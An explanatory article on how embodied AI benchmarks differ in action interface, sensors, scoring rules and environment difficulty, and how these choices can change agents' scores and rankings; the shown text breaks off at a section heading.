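# Comparing embodied AI agents that differ in action interface, sensors and environment difficulty

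## What does an embodied benchmark measure, and what must its designer choose?

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts through a body, either a physical robot or a simulated one. Researchers compare such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, often household chores in a simulator, with a rule for scoring each attempt. Benchmarks with similar tasks can require very different things of an agent, because designers give agents different bodies, commands, sensors and time limits.

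Two agents might each be told to put a mug from a kitchen counter into a closed cupboard. The first uses a magic pointer, an interface borrowed from video games. It turns its view towards the mug and issues a "pick" command, and the simulator attaches the mug to the agent. Another command opens the door. The second agent controls a robot arm. It has to bring the gripper to the mug, close it firmly enough to hold, open the door by its handle and get the mug onto the shelf without hitting the frame.

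Suppose each agent succeeds in 60 attempts out of 100. The pointing agent's commands always work, so its 40 failures all come from bad choices, such as picking up a bowl or trying to place the mug before opening the door. The arm agent has to open, grasp and place physically, and each step works 85% of the time. All three steps work in about 61% of attempts, so the arm agent can only reach 60 successes if it chooses correctly nearly every time. It is a much better planner than the pointing agent, and it also has a motor skill that the pointing agent never needed. These figures are invented, but equal success rates on a real leaderboard could hide the same differences in ability.

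### The loop between agent and environment

Researchers usually describe such tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the world moves to a new state that depends only on the previous state and that action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives only sensor readings, never the full state. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) formalizes tasks like the mug example in this way.

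| Symbol | Meaning | In the mug task | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, from the set S | State: the pose of every object and robot part | Mug on the counter, door shut, arm folded | The designer, through the scene and simulator |
| o, from O | Observation | A camera image in which a kettle may hide the mug | The designer's sensor rules, sometimes with choices left to the entrant |
| a, from A | Action | "Pick" at a point in the image, or a command to each joint | The designer, the entrant or both |
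| T(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | Transition: the probability of the next state, given the present state and action | The chance that closing the gripper leaves the mug held | The simulator and whatever software carries out the command |
| g, from G | Goal as the agent receives it | "Put the mug in the cupboard" | The designer |
| π(aₜ; g) | Policy: the probability of each action, given the goal and all earlier observations and actions | Look behind the kettle first, then reach | The agent |

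The state includes the position and rotation of each rigid part, so the cupboard counts as two parts, a frame and a door. An attempt starts in state s₀ and should end in any state in S⋆, the set of acceptable states. This set is usually large, since any spot on the shelf is acceptable. The experimenter uses S⋆ for scoring, but the agent gets only g, which may be a sentence, a picture, a set of coordinates, a list of logical conditions or an earlier visit to the room when it was tidy.

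Only the policy belongs wholly to the agent. When a designer replaces the pointer with the arm, the action set A changes, and so does the transition function T. The pointer's "pick" action takes the world from "mug on counter" to "mug held" almost every time, but no single joint command does this. The two agents share the initial state s₀ and the goal states S⋆ but face different decision processes. A success rate estimates how often one policy reaches S⋆ in one such process, so it describes the policy and the process together.

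Benchmark designers differ in how much they let entrants choose. *BEHAVIOR* (2021), a benchmark of 100 household activities, defines each activity without reference to any particular body and leaves the simulator to supply A and O. It then proposes two bodies, a two-handed humanoid avatar and a Fetch robot. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge is a competition built on the benchmark's successor. Its *Evaluation and Rules* restrict the policy's inputs to colour images, depth and the robot's own body readings, but let entrants bring their own robot and choose its controllers. The survey *Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that users of RLBench and ManiSkill3, two simulated manipulation suites, can also configure observations, action modes or controllers. Two papers can therefore report results under the same benchmark name after setting their agents different problems.

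### Rearrangement and the 2020 claim about comparison

Batra and his co-authors wanted a task definition that researchers could share across simulators, much as image classification had given computer vision a common target. They proposed rearrangement, in which an agent must bring a physical environment from its starting state to a specified goal state using only sensory observations. Examples include setting a table, loading a dishwasher and putting away a mug. They limited the definition to rigid and jointed objects, which excluded liquids, cloth and anything that involves cutting or melting. *BEHAVIOR* later added activities that involve soaking, cleaning, heating or freezing things.

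They declined to prescribe a body. They described a range of interfaces from the pointer to full physics, recommended the most realistic one available, and asked designers to document their choice. From this followed a claim about scores. A magic-pointer method, Batra and colleagues wrote, is "not directly comparable" to a method that has to work in full physics. Comparisons are fair only "at similar levels of abstraction and in similarly challenging environments". Both conditions have to hold. They named five axes along which evaluations differ:

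- Action abstraction: how much of the physical work of an action the interface does for the agent.
- Sensor suite: what the agent perceives, from exact object positions supplied by the simulator to noisy camera images.
- Interactability: what the agent can do to objects, for instance whether the cupboard has a working door.
- Complexity: how many objects there are to handle, how cluttered or hidden they are, and whether order matters.
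- Dynamicity: whether things move or change without the agent, and whether some changes are irreversible, such as a broken mug.

The claim is argued from the design of the tasks. The paper does not measure how much a score changes when the interface changes, and it gives no test for "similar", so a reader cannot tell whether an arm that grasps automatically is close enough to one that must squeeze. It proposes instead that everyone report the five axes, so that researchers can "begin to put the performance of different methods in context", which is much less than ranking them.

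The list also omits the agent's mobility and the novelty of the test rooms and objects, though the same paper treats each as a separate dimension elsewhere. It omits time limits too. The paper's five testbeds all involve rearrangement, but their action interfaces differ. In two of them, a room and a house to tidy, the agent uses a magic pointer. In the other three, it controls simulated arms that sweep cubes into a bin, arrange a tabletop or shelve groceries. Under the paper's rule, nobody should rank a pointer agent from the first group against an arm from the second. Agia (2021), in the undergraduate thesis *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-driven 3D Perception and Planning*, wrote that it was "nearly impossible to fairly compare methods" in the field because metrics, bodies and sensors all varied between studies.

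### What the score counts

The success rate is the share of attempts in which every goal condition holds. For N attempts, it is (s₁ + … + s_N) ÷ N, where sᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 otherwise. In the mug example, the conditions are "mug inside cupboard" and "door closed".

A partial-credit score, usually written Q, gives the share of conditions met. *BEHAVIOR* allows for goals that an agent can satisfy in several ways. Its authors write the goal as a set of alternatives C₁, C₂ and so on, each a list of conditions, and define

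Q = the maximum, over all alternatives Cᵢ, of (conditions in Cᵢ that are true) ÷ (conditions in Cᵢ).

The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge scores each attempt by the fraction of goal conditions met when it ends, then ranks entrants by their average over 100 tasks. If a task can be completed with either of two mugs, the agent gets credit for the one closer to completion. The *SCOPER* benchmark (2026) also computes the fraction within each attempt before averaging, so that a task with twelve conditions does not outweigh a task with two.

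Partial credit can reward an agent for conditions that were already met before it acted. In the mug example, the door is closed at the start, so an agent that does nothing scores 0.5. An agent that opens the door and then drops the mug scores 0, and one that puts the mug on the shelf but leaves the door open scores 0.5, the same as the idle agent. In *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a test of robot policies on industrial handling, five policies each made 360 attempts and none completed a task. They still scored between 11.2% and 12.5% on a partial measure, the share of destination slots correctly filled. The share already filled before the robot moved was 12.3%.

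The same accident can affect success rates. *WorldLeague* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) tested 13 systems on 60 simulated robot tasks, including one whose goal was already met at the start. The paper excluded that task for five systems but kept it for the other eight, including Jev-1.14.0, which succeeded at no other task.

Q and success rate can differ widely even when credit is earned honestly. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports both for 100 household tasks. Q was at least 0.8 on 34 of them, but five of those 34 had success rates of 40% or lower. Food storage reached a Q of 0.8375 with one full success in ten attempts. Someone who wants the food put away cares about the success rate, but a developer learns more from Q, which shows that the agent does most of the work and keeps failing at something near the end. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a manipulation benchmark,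 uses both measures for this reason.

The designer must also choose when to check for success. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of language-model agents that operate robots, counts an attempt as successful if the goal holds at any simulation step, even if the agent later undoes it. A mug that sits on the shelf for an instant and then topples out can pass under this rule but would fail if only the final state counted.

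None of these formulas measures what happens to the rest of the kitchen. Batra and colleagues thought that an agent that reaches the goal by wrecking the room should not count as successful, so they added a yes-or-no "do no harm" test that the agent must pass to score above zero. In the simplest version, every object unrelated to the task must end up roughly where it began. Designers could also limit the forces on objects. *Visual Room Rearrangement* (2021) implements a version of this test as "% Fixed (Strict)". The score is zero if the agent displaces any object that was in its proper place. Otherwise it is 1 − (objects misplaced at the end) ÷ (objects misplaced at the start).

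Not all later designers kept the 2020 proposal's test for disturbance. In *BEHAVIOR*, the disturbance an agent causes is a secondary measure, separate from Q. The 2026 Challenge ranks agents only by goal conditions, breaking ties by time, distance travelled and hand movement. An arm that knocks three glasses off the counter while reaching for the mug would score zero under the 2020 proposal but full marks in the Challenge, if the goal conditions do not include the glasses.

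Where the test does apply, it is harder on some interfaces than on others. A pointer agent has no arm that could knock objects over. In *Visual Room Rearrangement*, the simulator also places a held object in its exact goal pose if that pose is in view and within 1.5 metres, so the strict score mainly penalizes agents that move the wrong object. With a physical arm, the same formula would also penalize clumsy handling.

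### Method, component or system

How closely conditions have to match depends on what the reader wants to compare, such as learning methods, components like planners, or whole systems as someone would deploy them.

A learning method is a procedure that turns data or practice into a policy. One trained policy is a single sample of what the method can produce, so running it a thousand times reveals little about the next policy. In *Same Label, Different Interface*, Sangwan and Zhang (2026) therefore trained ten policies from scratch for each condition in their study of simulated assembly and counted each policy as one sample. They also separate the effect of changing the interface on a given learner from the best result each interface allows. Measuring the first requires holding the learner's settings and training budget fixed, while measuring the second requires retuning the learner for each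 interface. A claim that one method learns better than another requires testing both with the same A, O and T, and here the 2020 rule applies in full.

To measure one component of an agent, a benchmark has to keep everything else the same. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) divides the decision-making part of a robot into a foundation model and a harness, the software that assembles the model's observations, keeps its memory and gives it tools. It cites a study in which performance rose substantially when the system could remember earlier executions. The planner and the motion model were held fixed, so the gain can be credited to the memory.

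*Labference* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory robots, isolates a component by supplying or replacing one specified input or output and letting the rest of the system run to a physical outcome. If a robot fails with its own estimate of a mug's position but succeeds with the correct one, perception caused at least part of the failure. Such tests are less common than they should be. *RUIBench* (2026), a study of robot-use interfaces, notes that developers typically build an interface inside one system, which makes the interface's separate effect hard to isolate.

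In *WorldLeague*, Zhou and colleagues treat the interface as part of the system being evaluated. Eight vision-language models, which take in images and text, chose motions that a controller carried out on one simulated robot. Five other policies, which produce robot motions directly, drove different robots through their native controls. The best of the eight, Claude Fable 5.2, achieved 13 of 60 goals, while the best of the five achieved 3 of 59. *WorldLeague* argues that requiring a single interface would have limited which systems could be compared.

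That seems defensible as a ranking of complete systems on shared goals, although each system attempted each task only once in the main comparison. The ranking doesn't show that vision-language models are better at moving robots, because a controller did the moving for them. It also doesn't show how the five policies would have performed with the same help.

The argument for comparing whole systems holds only if a real robot could have the interface. A manufacturer can ship a motion controller but not a magic pointer, so the pointer agent's 60 out of 100 in the kitchen measures how well it chooses what to do with the mug. To act on those choices, a robot would still need an arm and the skill to use it.

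## How do action interfaces range from a magic pointer to full physics?

The pointing agent and the arm agent in the kitchen are far apart on a scale with several other levels. Batra and colleagues ordered part of this scale from the most abstract interface to the most realistic. With each step toward realism, the agent has to do more of the physical work: reaching the mug, avoiding collisions, gripping, carrying the weight and letting go.

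### The mug task at five levels

At the most abstract level, the agent chooses and orders named skills, such as "go to cupboard" or "put mug on shelf", and software carries them out. Sometimes the software skips the motion. The *ManipulaTHOR API Reference* for AI2-THOR, a household simulator from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), includes a "Teleport" action that moves the agent to any free position in the scene in one step. Ai2's *Interactive Physics* describes another action that sets an object down at given coordinates on a surface, so a mug could cross the kitchen without anyone carrying it. Habitat, a simulator that began at Facebook AI Research, has comparable options. Its *actions module* lists "oracle" navigation, in which the simulator supplies the route, and symbolic actions in PDDL, a planning language for stating what each action requires and changes.

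With discrete grasping, the agent has to walk to the counter and face the mug before it can pick it up. Batra and colleagues mention this level only in passing, but AI2-THOR's standard pickup action is close to it. The agent gives the mug's identifier, and by default the mug teleports to a fixed spot in front of the camera. The action fails if the mug is out of range, if something blocks the hand or if the held mug would overlap the furniture. Ai2 has pre-marked which objects an agent can lift. If the agent lifts a plate with an egg on it, the egg stays on the plate.

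Releasing the mug is almost as easy at this level. The agent names a container or surface, and the simulator finds a place for the mug there. A setting determines whether AI2-THOR fixes the mug where it lands or lets the physics engine settle it. If the physics engine settles it, the mug may roll off a sloping surface, and the same command can end differently on different runs.

With a magic pointer, the agent chooses a point in its camera image instead of naming an object. The simulator casts a ray a short distance through that point and picks up the first object the ray hits. The agent can then turn the object freely and release it with another command. Designers can have the simulator drop the object a short distance or place it in the same position relative to the agent as at pickup.

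A held mug can still bump into things, so the pointer agent faces some rudimentary physics. Some designs also add a virtual "backpack" of fixed capacity, which can change how the agent has to plan. An agent that needs a free hand to open the cupboard must open it before fetching the mug, unless it can stow the mug first. Habitat's nearest equivalent to the pointer is a gaze grasp. AI Habitat's *GazeGraspAction class* checks whether an object is at the centre of the frame and within range.

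At the next level, the agent has an arm, but the simulator still does the grasping. The arm may be kinematic, so the simulator puts it in the commanded position without computing forces. The agent must now stand where the arm can reach the mug and find a path for the hand between the kettle and the wall. Once the hand is close enough, a "pick" command attaches the mug to it.

Users can set how close the hand must be to pick up an object. Ai2 gives the hand of AI2-THOR's arm agent a "magnet sphere" with a radius between 4 and 50 centimetres. The pick command lifts every movable object inside the sphere, unless the agent specifies which ones to lift. At 4 centimetres the hand has to come right up to a mug, while at 50 it can pick up a mug and a kettle together from across the counter. The original version of Habitat's Home Assistant Benchmark used 15 centimetres.

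Users of the same arm agent can also adjust how it handles collisions. They can let the arm pass through the agent's own body, stop it from moving objects heavier than a chosen mass, or lengthen the physics time step, which leaves fewer collision checks along the arm's path. So two papers could both describe their interface as AI2-THOR with abstracted grasping but set quite different reaching problems.

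OmniGibson, the simulator behind the BEHAVIOR Challenge, has two modes that fall between this level and full physics. OmniGibson's *untucked_arm_pose_robot* documents a robot class in which the "sticky" mode attaches any object that touches the gripper's fingers. The "assisted" mode also requires the object to be between the fingers, so brushing the outside of the mug is not enough. The default "physical" mode relies only on friction and finger force.

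Under full physics control, the agent must close its fingers around the mug, squeeze hard enough to carry its weight, and release it over the shelf without tipping it. The simulator only calculates the effects of the forces. Perception is also harder, because the agent has to work out where to grip the mug. The difficulty still depends on settings such as finger friction, which OmniGibson users can change.

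| Level | Reach | Collisions | Grip and weight | Release | Simulators that offer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named skill or teleport | Simulator | Simulator | Simulator | Simulator | AI2-THOR, Habitat |
| Discrete grasping | Agent walks within range | Mostly simulator | Simulator | Agent names the place | AI2-THOR |
| Magic pointer | Agent walks within range and aims | Agent, for its body and the held object | Simulator | Agent chooses the spot and angle | AI2-THOR, Habitat (gaze grasp) |
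| Abstracted grasping | Agent moves the arm | Agent, as far as the settings enforce them | Simulator, wholly or mostly | Agent positions the hand, simulator detaches the object | AI2-THOR (arm agent), Habitat (magic and suction grasps), OmniGibson (sticky and assisted) |
| Full physics | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | OmniGibson (physical), SAPIEN, RLBench (see below) |

A single simulator can support several levels of action interface. *AI2-THOR* (2017) describes two agents that grasp with an arm and three that pick things up by high-level command, all in the same rooms. AI Habitat lets users mix levels within one agent. They can choose an arm that moves by simulated motors or one that jumps to the commanded position, and combine either with the magic or suction grasps in *grip_actions*.

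Batra and colleagues classed RLBench as full physics in 2020, together with SAPIEN, the simulator on which the ManiSkill suite runs. But RLBench runs on a library called PyRep, whose gripper has a "grasp" function that attaches a detected object to the hand to "fake" a grasp. Anyone who wants full physics from RLBench has to check that the chosen gripper mode does not call this function.

Ai2 has since moved towards more realistic action interfaces. *MolmoSpaces, an open ecosystem for embodied AI* (2026) describes Ai2's earlier simulators as relying on "magic grasps" without realistic contact forces, and introduces a platform that uses physics engines such as MuJoCo. The platform includes more than 42 million ready-made grasp positions for about 48,000 objects. An agent that could look these up during a test would have to carry out a grasp but not find one, which is easier than full physics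 as Batra and colleagues described it.

The scale combines how much the agent must specify with whether physical forces move the objects, and these can vary separately. For example, a real robot can have a pointing interface. In Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Grasping Demo*, a vision-language model receives a description of an object and returns its pixel coordinates. A second model then tracks the object's outline while the arm follows a scripted sequence of movements. The first model picks out an object by its location, as the pointer agent does in the kitchen, but the robot can still fail to grasp a mug because it slips.

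### Which commands does the arm receive?

Interfaces with full physics can still differ in what the agent sends to the arm. Batra and colleagues listed three choices: whether the agent commands the joints or the hand, whether it specifies positions or forces, and how finely it controls the gripper.

A joint command sets the angles of joints such as the shoulder and elbow. A hand command specifies the gripper's position and rotation, and software then calculates joint angles that put it there, which is called inverse kinematics. Both can describe the same motion, but they pose different learning problems. The hand's position relates directly to where a target object, such as a mug, appears in the image. An agent that commands joints must also learn the geometry of its own arm, but it avoids the errors that inverse kinematics can introduce.

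Most policies do not set motor forces directly. A controller between the policy and the motors turns a target into torque, the turning force at each joint. Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, give two common forms:

Position control: τ = Kₚ(q′ − q) − Kᵥv

Velocity control: τ = Kᵥ(v′ − v)

Here τ is the torque, q and v are the joint's current position and velocity, and q′ and v′ are the targets. Kₚ sets the stiffness and Kᵥ the damping. If the gripper catches on the cupboard frame under position control, q stays short of q′ and the arm keeps pushing, harder if Kₚ is high. Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation* that some researchers let the policy influence this force. The policy can command force directly or implicitly through impedance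 control, which regulates how stiffly the arm responds to contact.

Targets can also be absolute or relative. "Set the elbow to 74 degrees" is an absolute command, and "bend the elbow 3 degrees further" is a relative, or delta, command. Many current policies predict an action chunk, a series of commands that the robot carries out before the policy predicts again.

### How much the choice of command matters

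Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, tested these choices by imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy demonstrations. They trained more than 500 models and ran over 13,000 attempts on real robots. In the main single-arm experiment, the tasks were to touch a cube, pick up a cup, and put a cup on a plate, with 250 demonstrations for each. Attempts could earn partial credit. In the plate task, for example, touching the cup scored 0.5, and lifting it but missing the plate scored 0.75.

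They compared two ways of learning. Regression trains the network to output a single series of actions as close as possible to the demonstrator's. If some demonstrators went round the kettle to the left and others to the right, the network may average the two routes and hit the kettle. Flow matching trains the network to turn random noise into actions, so it can represent both routes and pick one. The average scores over the three tasks, out of 100, were as follows.

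| Command | Example | Regression | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute hand position | "Put the hand 52 cm in front of the base" | 69.0 | 74.0 |
| Delta hand position | "Move the hand 2 cm forward" | 89.6 | 91.4 |
| Absolute joint angles | "Set the elbow to 74 degrees" | 77.3 | 85.0 |
| Delta joint angles | "Bend the elbow 3 degrees further" | 88.0 | 95.9 |

Flow matching has the higher average in every row. Its 1.8-point lead with delta hand commands is within the standard error of about 2 points on each score, but its lead with delta joint commands is clearer. Changing from absolute to delta commands moves the average by 11 to 21 points, while changing the learning method moves it by 2 to 8. Regression with delta hand commands (89.6) therefore beats flow matching with absolute hand commands (74.0), and a reader who saw only those two results would wrongly conclude that regression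 was the better method by more than 15 points.

That reversal is fragile. When Feng and colleagues trained one policy on all three tasks together, flow matching scored slightly higher in the same two combinations, 87.5 against 86.0. The ranking under matched commands doesn't always hold either. On ten simulated tasks from the RoboTwin 2.0 suite, regression succeeded more often than flow matching with absolute joint commands, 40.0% against 32.3%. The two were nearly level with absolute hand commands, at 26.7% and 26.0%, and flow matching led with both kinds of delta command.

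The study concludes that delta commands consistently do better. Most of its averages support this, though on a two-armed task flow matching scored 74.7 with absolute joint commands and 74.6 with delta ones. The results are less clear on whether to command the joints or the hand. With delta commands and only 100 demonstrations per task, regression averaged 75.6 over four tasks when commanding the hand and 69.7 when commanding the joints. With 500 demonstrations, it did slightly better commanding the joints, by 91.3 to 90.0. Hand commands also improved relative to joint commands when the researchers trained on two different robots together or adapted a pretrained policy. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a hand position, unlike an elbow angle, meaning much the same thing on any arm.

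### Two meanings of "delta"

When a policy predicts a chunk of delta commands, each one needs a starting point. A step-wise delta counts from the position that the previous command aimed for. A chunk-wise delta counts from where the robot was when the chunk began. If s is that starting position and zⱼ is the policy's j-th output, the j-th target is

step-wise: s + z₁ + z₂ + … + zⱼ

chunk-wise: s + zⱼ

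Feng and colleagues trained with chunks of 60 commands. If every output is wrong by 1 millimetre in the same direction, the step-wise target is off by 60 millimetres after 60 commands, enough for a robot reaching for a mug to miss the handle, while the chunk-wise target is off by only 1 millimetre.

Their general result covers any pattern of errors. Let δ be an upper limit on the combined size of all the output errors in a chunk of k commands (the square root of the sum of their squares). Step-wise addition corresponds to multiplying the list of errors by Lₖ, a square table of numbers with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. The combined error in the targets can then be as large as

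δ × 1 ÷ (2 sin(π ÷ (4k + 2))) ≈ δ × (2k + 1) ÷ π.

The proof starts from the inverse of Lₖ, which takes differences between neighbouring targets and has a known smallest stretching factor. The largest stretching factor of Lₖ is 1 divided by that number. This largest factor is about 38.5 for 60 commands and grows in proportion to chunk length. Chunk-wise and absolute commands have no running sum, so their factor is always 1.

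This is a worst case, because errors in random directions partly cancel. Independent errors of about 1 millimetre would typically put the sixtieth step-wise target off by 8 millimetres. The comparison also assumes the same δ for both kinds of delta, although a chunk-wise policy must predict larger movements further ahead. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that predictions become more uncertain further into the future. But in their experiments on the three single-arm tasks, chunk-wise commands did better every time, by more than 10% on average.

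The researchers therefore used chunk-wise deltas in their main comparison. The robot carried out 30 commands at a time under delta control and 60 under absolute control because those numbers worked best, so the scores in the table compare interfaces after some tuning of each. Readers of a paper that reports only "delta hand commands" can't tell whether errors add up or how long the robot moves before the policy predicts again.

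### Four interfaces in simulation and on a real arm

Azimi and colleagues asked how the type of command affects policies that learn only in a simulator and then move to a real robot. The policies used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Their main task was to lift a small red block with a Franka Emika Panda arm that had a camera on its wrist. All four interfaces ran at 25 commands per second.

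| Command | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm (12 attempts) | Median time on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 98–100% | 100% | 3.6 s |
| Joint position increment | 98–100% | 100% | 2.1 s |
| Hand position increment | 98–100% | 42% | 14.8 s |
| Hand velocity | 98–100% | 0% | 9.0 s |

The choice of action interface hardly affected success in simulation, but on the real arm some policies always worked and one never did. The policy with hand position increments often dragged the block towards the robot's base before lifting it, and it reached 42% success only after the researchers limited how far back the hand could go. The hand-velocity policy drifted into unstable positions or left the workspace.

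Azimi and colleagues suspect that inverse kinematics is the cause, though they did not isolate it. Small differences between the simulated arm and the real one lead to wrong joint targets, and the calculation can produce abrupt movements that real motors cannot follow. For each interface, they tested the two policies with the highest simulated returns on the real arm and reported the better one, so each figure describes one trained policy. Twelve successes against none is still a large difference, but a new round of training might change the 42%.

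The other task was to push the block as far as possible within 12 seconds. Joint velocity did best again, with a median of 0.41 metres, followed by joint position increments with 0.10 metres. But joint velocity also had a median of eight collisions per attempt, while joint position increments had none. A benchmark that limited contact forces, as Batra and colleagues suggested for their do-no-harm test, might reverse this ranking. Aljalbout and colleagues had earlier found joint velocity the best overall choice for moving reaching and pushing policies from simulation to a real Panda.

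The two 2026 studies reported different results for hand commands. Increments of hand position scored about 90 in the experiments of Feng and colleagues and worked in 5 of 12 attempts for Azimi and colleagues. Feng and colleagues trained their policies on demonstrations from the real robot, so the training data already reflected how that arm responds to commands, whereas Azimi and colleagues trained theirs on a simulated arm. The robots, tasks and learning methods also differed, so neither study shows that hand commands are good or bad in general.

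### Is the control signal part of the test or part of the entry?

Suppose one team enters the regression policy that scored 89.6 and another enters the flow-matching policy that scored 74.0. The first team wins if each team may choose its own command, but it would have lost, at least on those three tasks, if the organizers had fixed the command for everyone.

For a full physics simulation, Batra and colleagues suggested hand-position control with a gripper that only opens or closes. They still leaned towards letting teams choose, and considered it reasonable to treat the choice as "part of the algorithm designer's prerogative", because every combination is realistic on real robots. Benchmarks since then have differed in how much choice they allow. RLBench's designers let users choose the command but ask them to keep the Franka Panda arm for benchmarking. Meta-World's *Action Space* fixes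 the command as four numbers, three for hand movement and one for the gripper. RoboEval's *Action Modes* allow only joint positions, but users can choose between absolute and delta.

Real robots can accept several kinds of command. Rethink Robotics' *Arm Control Modes Baxter Sawyer* describes an interface that accepts joint positions, velocities and torques on the company's two robots, and Azimi and colleagues ran all four of their interfaces on a real Panda. They also tried torque commands, but found them harder to train with and unstable in simulation. On the real arm, torque control needed extra software to counteract gravity, so they left it for later work. A command can therefore be available on a real robot and still be much harder to use. A simulator may not reveal this difficulty, since all four interfaces looked equally good in simulated picking.

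A command's availability also doesn't determine by itself whether a comparison is fair. In a ranking of complete robots, a better command is a legitimate advantage, but in a comparison of learning methods, it can affect the results more than the difference between the methods does.

Fixing one command type makes the methods easier to compare, but the result depends on which type the organizers picked. On the RoboTwin tasks, absolute joint commands would have put regression ahead by about 8 points, while delta joint commands would have put flow matching ahead by about 2. A claim about learning methods is safer if it holds under several command types, and Feng and colleagues set up their experiment to test several.

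The appeal to real robots rules out the magnet sphere and the sticky fingers, but it allows any software that a physical robot could run, which is more than Batra and colleagues discussed. That would include Hello Robot's scripted grasp and the hand-written picking script that Azimi and colleagues tested on their real arm. Their script lifted the block every time, although it took a median of 16 seconds. A team could bring such a script to a full physics benchmark, have its agent point at the mug and leave the grasp to the script. Organizers who want the agent to learn grasping for itself would need an explicit rule against such scripts, because a real robot could run them.

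## How much do scores and rankings change with the action interface?

Changing the action interface can reverse the ranking of two agents without any change to the agents themselves. Suppose, again with invented figures, that agent A chooses the right steps for the mug task in 95% of its attempts but carries them out with a robot arm only 40% of the time. Agent B chooses the right steps in 70% of attempts and carries them out 80% of the time.

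| Interface | Agent A | Agent B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic pointer that never fails | 0.95 × 1 = 95% | 0.70 × 1 = 70% | A wins by 25 points |
| Full physics control | 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% | 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% | B wins by 18 points |

This is a rank reversal, in which the agent that scores higher changes with the conditions. Each score is p × e, where p is the agent's rate of correct planning and e is its rate of successful execution. A's planning rate is 1.36 times B's, so B scores higher whenever its execution rate is more than 1.36 times A's. B therefore scores higher with the arm, where its execution rate is twice A's, but lower with the pointer, where the two execution rates are equal.

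Abstracted grasping lies in between. Suppose the interface makes a share h of otherwise failed executions succeed, as when a magnet sphere picks up a mug that the fingers would have missed. The execution rate then rises from e to e + h(1 − e), so A scores 0.38 + 0.57h and B scores 0.56 + 0.14h. A overtakes B when h exceeds about 0.42. A designer could therefore change the ranking unintentionally by making the magnet sphere slightly larger.

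### What the arithmetic assumes

Multiplying the two rates assumes that planning and execution are independent, meaning that an agent is equally likely to execute a task successfully whether or not it plans it well. In this example, B ranks above A even without that assumption, provided that 40% and 80% are the shares of all attempts in which the agent's arm can carry out the task. A scores at most 40% because it cannot succeed when its arm fails. B plans wrongly in 30% of attempts and its arm fails in 20%, so it scores at least 50% even if the two kinds of failure never occur in the same attempt.

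The assumption of a perfect pointer matters more, since an agent can miss. If both agents aim equally well, both scores fall by the same proportion and A stays ahead. But if A aims correctly 70% of the time and B 98%, A scores 66.5% and B scores 68.6%, so B leads on both interfaces.

The planning rate may also change with the interface. An agent with an arm, unlike one with a pointer, has to decide where to stand and from which side to approach the mug. A's planning rate could be lower with the arm than the 95% it reached with the pointer, which would widen B's lead.

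Finally, the example gives each agent one try. Suppose instead that a failed grasp leaves the mug in place and the agents can try again. With two tries, A's execution rate rises from 40% to 64% and B's from 80% to 96%, and B still leads by 67 to 61. With three tries, the rates are 78% and 99%, and A leads by 74 to 69. The better planner now leads again under full physics because more tries can make up for failed grasps but can't fix a wrong plan.

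### The same tasks with less ready-made software

To measure how much scores depend on the interface, an experimenter has to give the same models the same tasks and change what the interface supplies. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with coding agents, which are language models that control a robot by writing programs. The programs call primitives, ready-made operations such as "find the red cube" or "solve the arm's joint angles". Earlier coding agents had often relied on primitives as specific as "stack these objects in order", so nobody could tell how much of their success came from the model and how much from the engineers who wrote the primitives.

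The main benchmark has seven simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking two cubes, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, restacking cubes, lifting an object with two arms, and passing an object from one arm to the other. The paper gives the number of models as 12 but lists 13, ranging from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. The tests are divided into tiers, each with a fixed combination of primitives, perception and feedback. Each model made 100 attempts at each task in each tier.

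With high-level primitives, a program that stacks a red cube on a green one can be very short. It gets the positions of both cubes and a grasp for the red one, moves the hand to the red cube, closes the gripper, moves above the green cube and opens the gripper. With low-level primitives, the program has to get a camera image and call a vision model to outline the red cube. It then passes the outline to a grasp planner, converts the proposed grasps from the camera's coordinates to the robot's, picks one and calls a solver for the joint angles before the arm can move.

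Even the low-level primitives include a grasp planner and an inverse-kinematics solver, and a cube can still slip out of the gripper with the high-level ones. All the tiers therefore fall under full physics control, with different amounts of software on top. The experiment tests a smaller change in interface than switching from a magic pointer to an arm.

| Tier | Knowledge of the objects | Primitives | Examples of how to use them | Programs per attempt |
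|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Exact positions and outlines from the simulator | High-level | No | One |
| S2 | Estimates from colour and depth images | High-level | No | One |
| S3 | Estimates from colour and depth images | Low-level | Yes | One |
| S4 | Estimates from colour and depth images | Low-level | No | One |
| M4 | As in S3, plus a written description of the scene and of what has changed | Low-level | Yes | Several, with feedback |

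Three further tiers, M1 to M3, combine high-level primitives with repeated programs and different kinds of feedback, including visual feedback.

Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. At S4, the best models averaged a little over 30%. Some low-level programs crashed before finishing, but Fu and colleagues found that these crashes explained only part of the fall.

The fall from S1 to S4 reflects changes in privileged information and usage examples as well as in abstraction. Moving from S1 to S2 keeps the primitives at the same level but removes privileged information, meaning facts that a simulator knows but a robot's own sensors would not supply. Moving from S2 to S3 replaces the primitives and also adds usage examples. Since almost all the models did better with examples, the drop at that step probably understates the effect of losing the high-level primitives. Moving from S3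 to S4 only removes the examples.

Comparing S2 with S4 is the cleanest test of abstraction in this design, because they differ only in their primitives. Both use the same kind of perception, provide no examples and allow one program. The average also fell from S2 to S4, so part of the loss comes from giving the models less ready-made software.

### How good could a program be?

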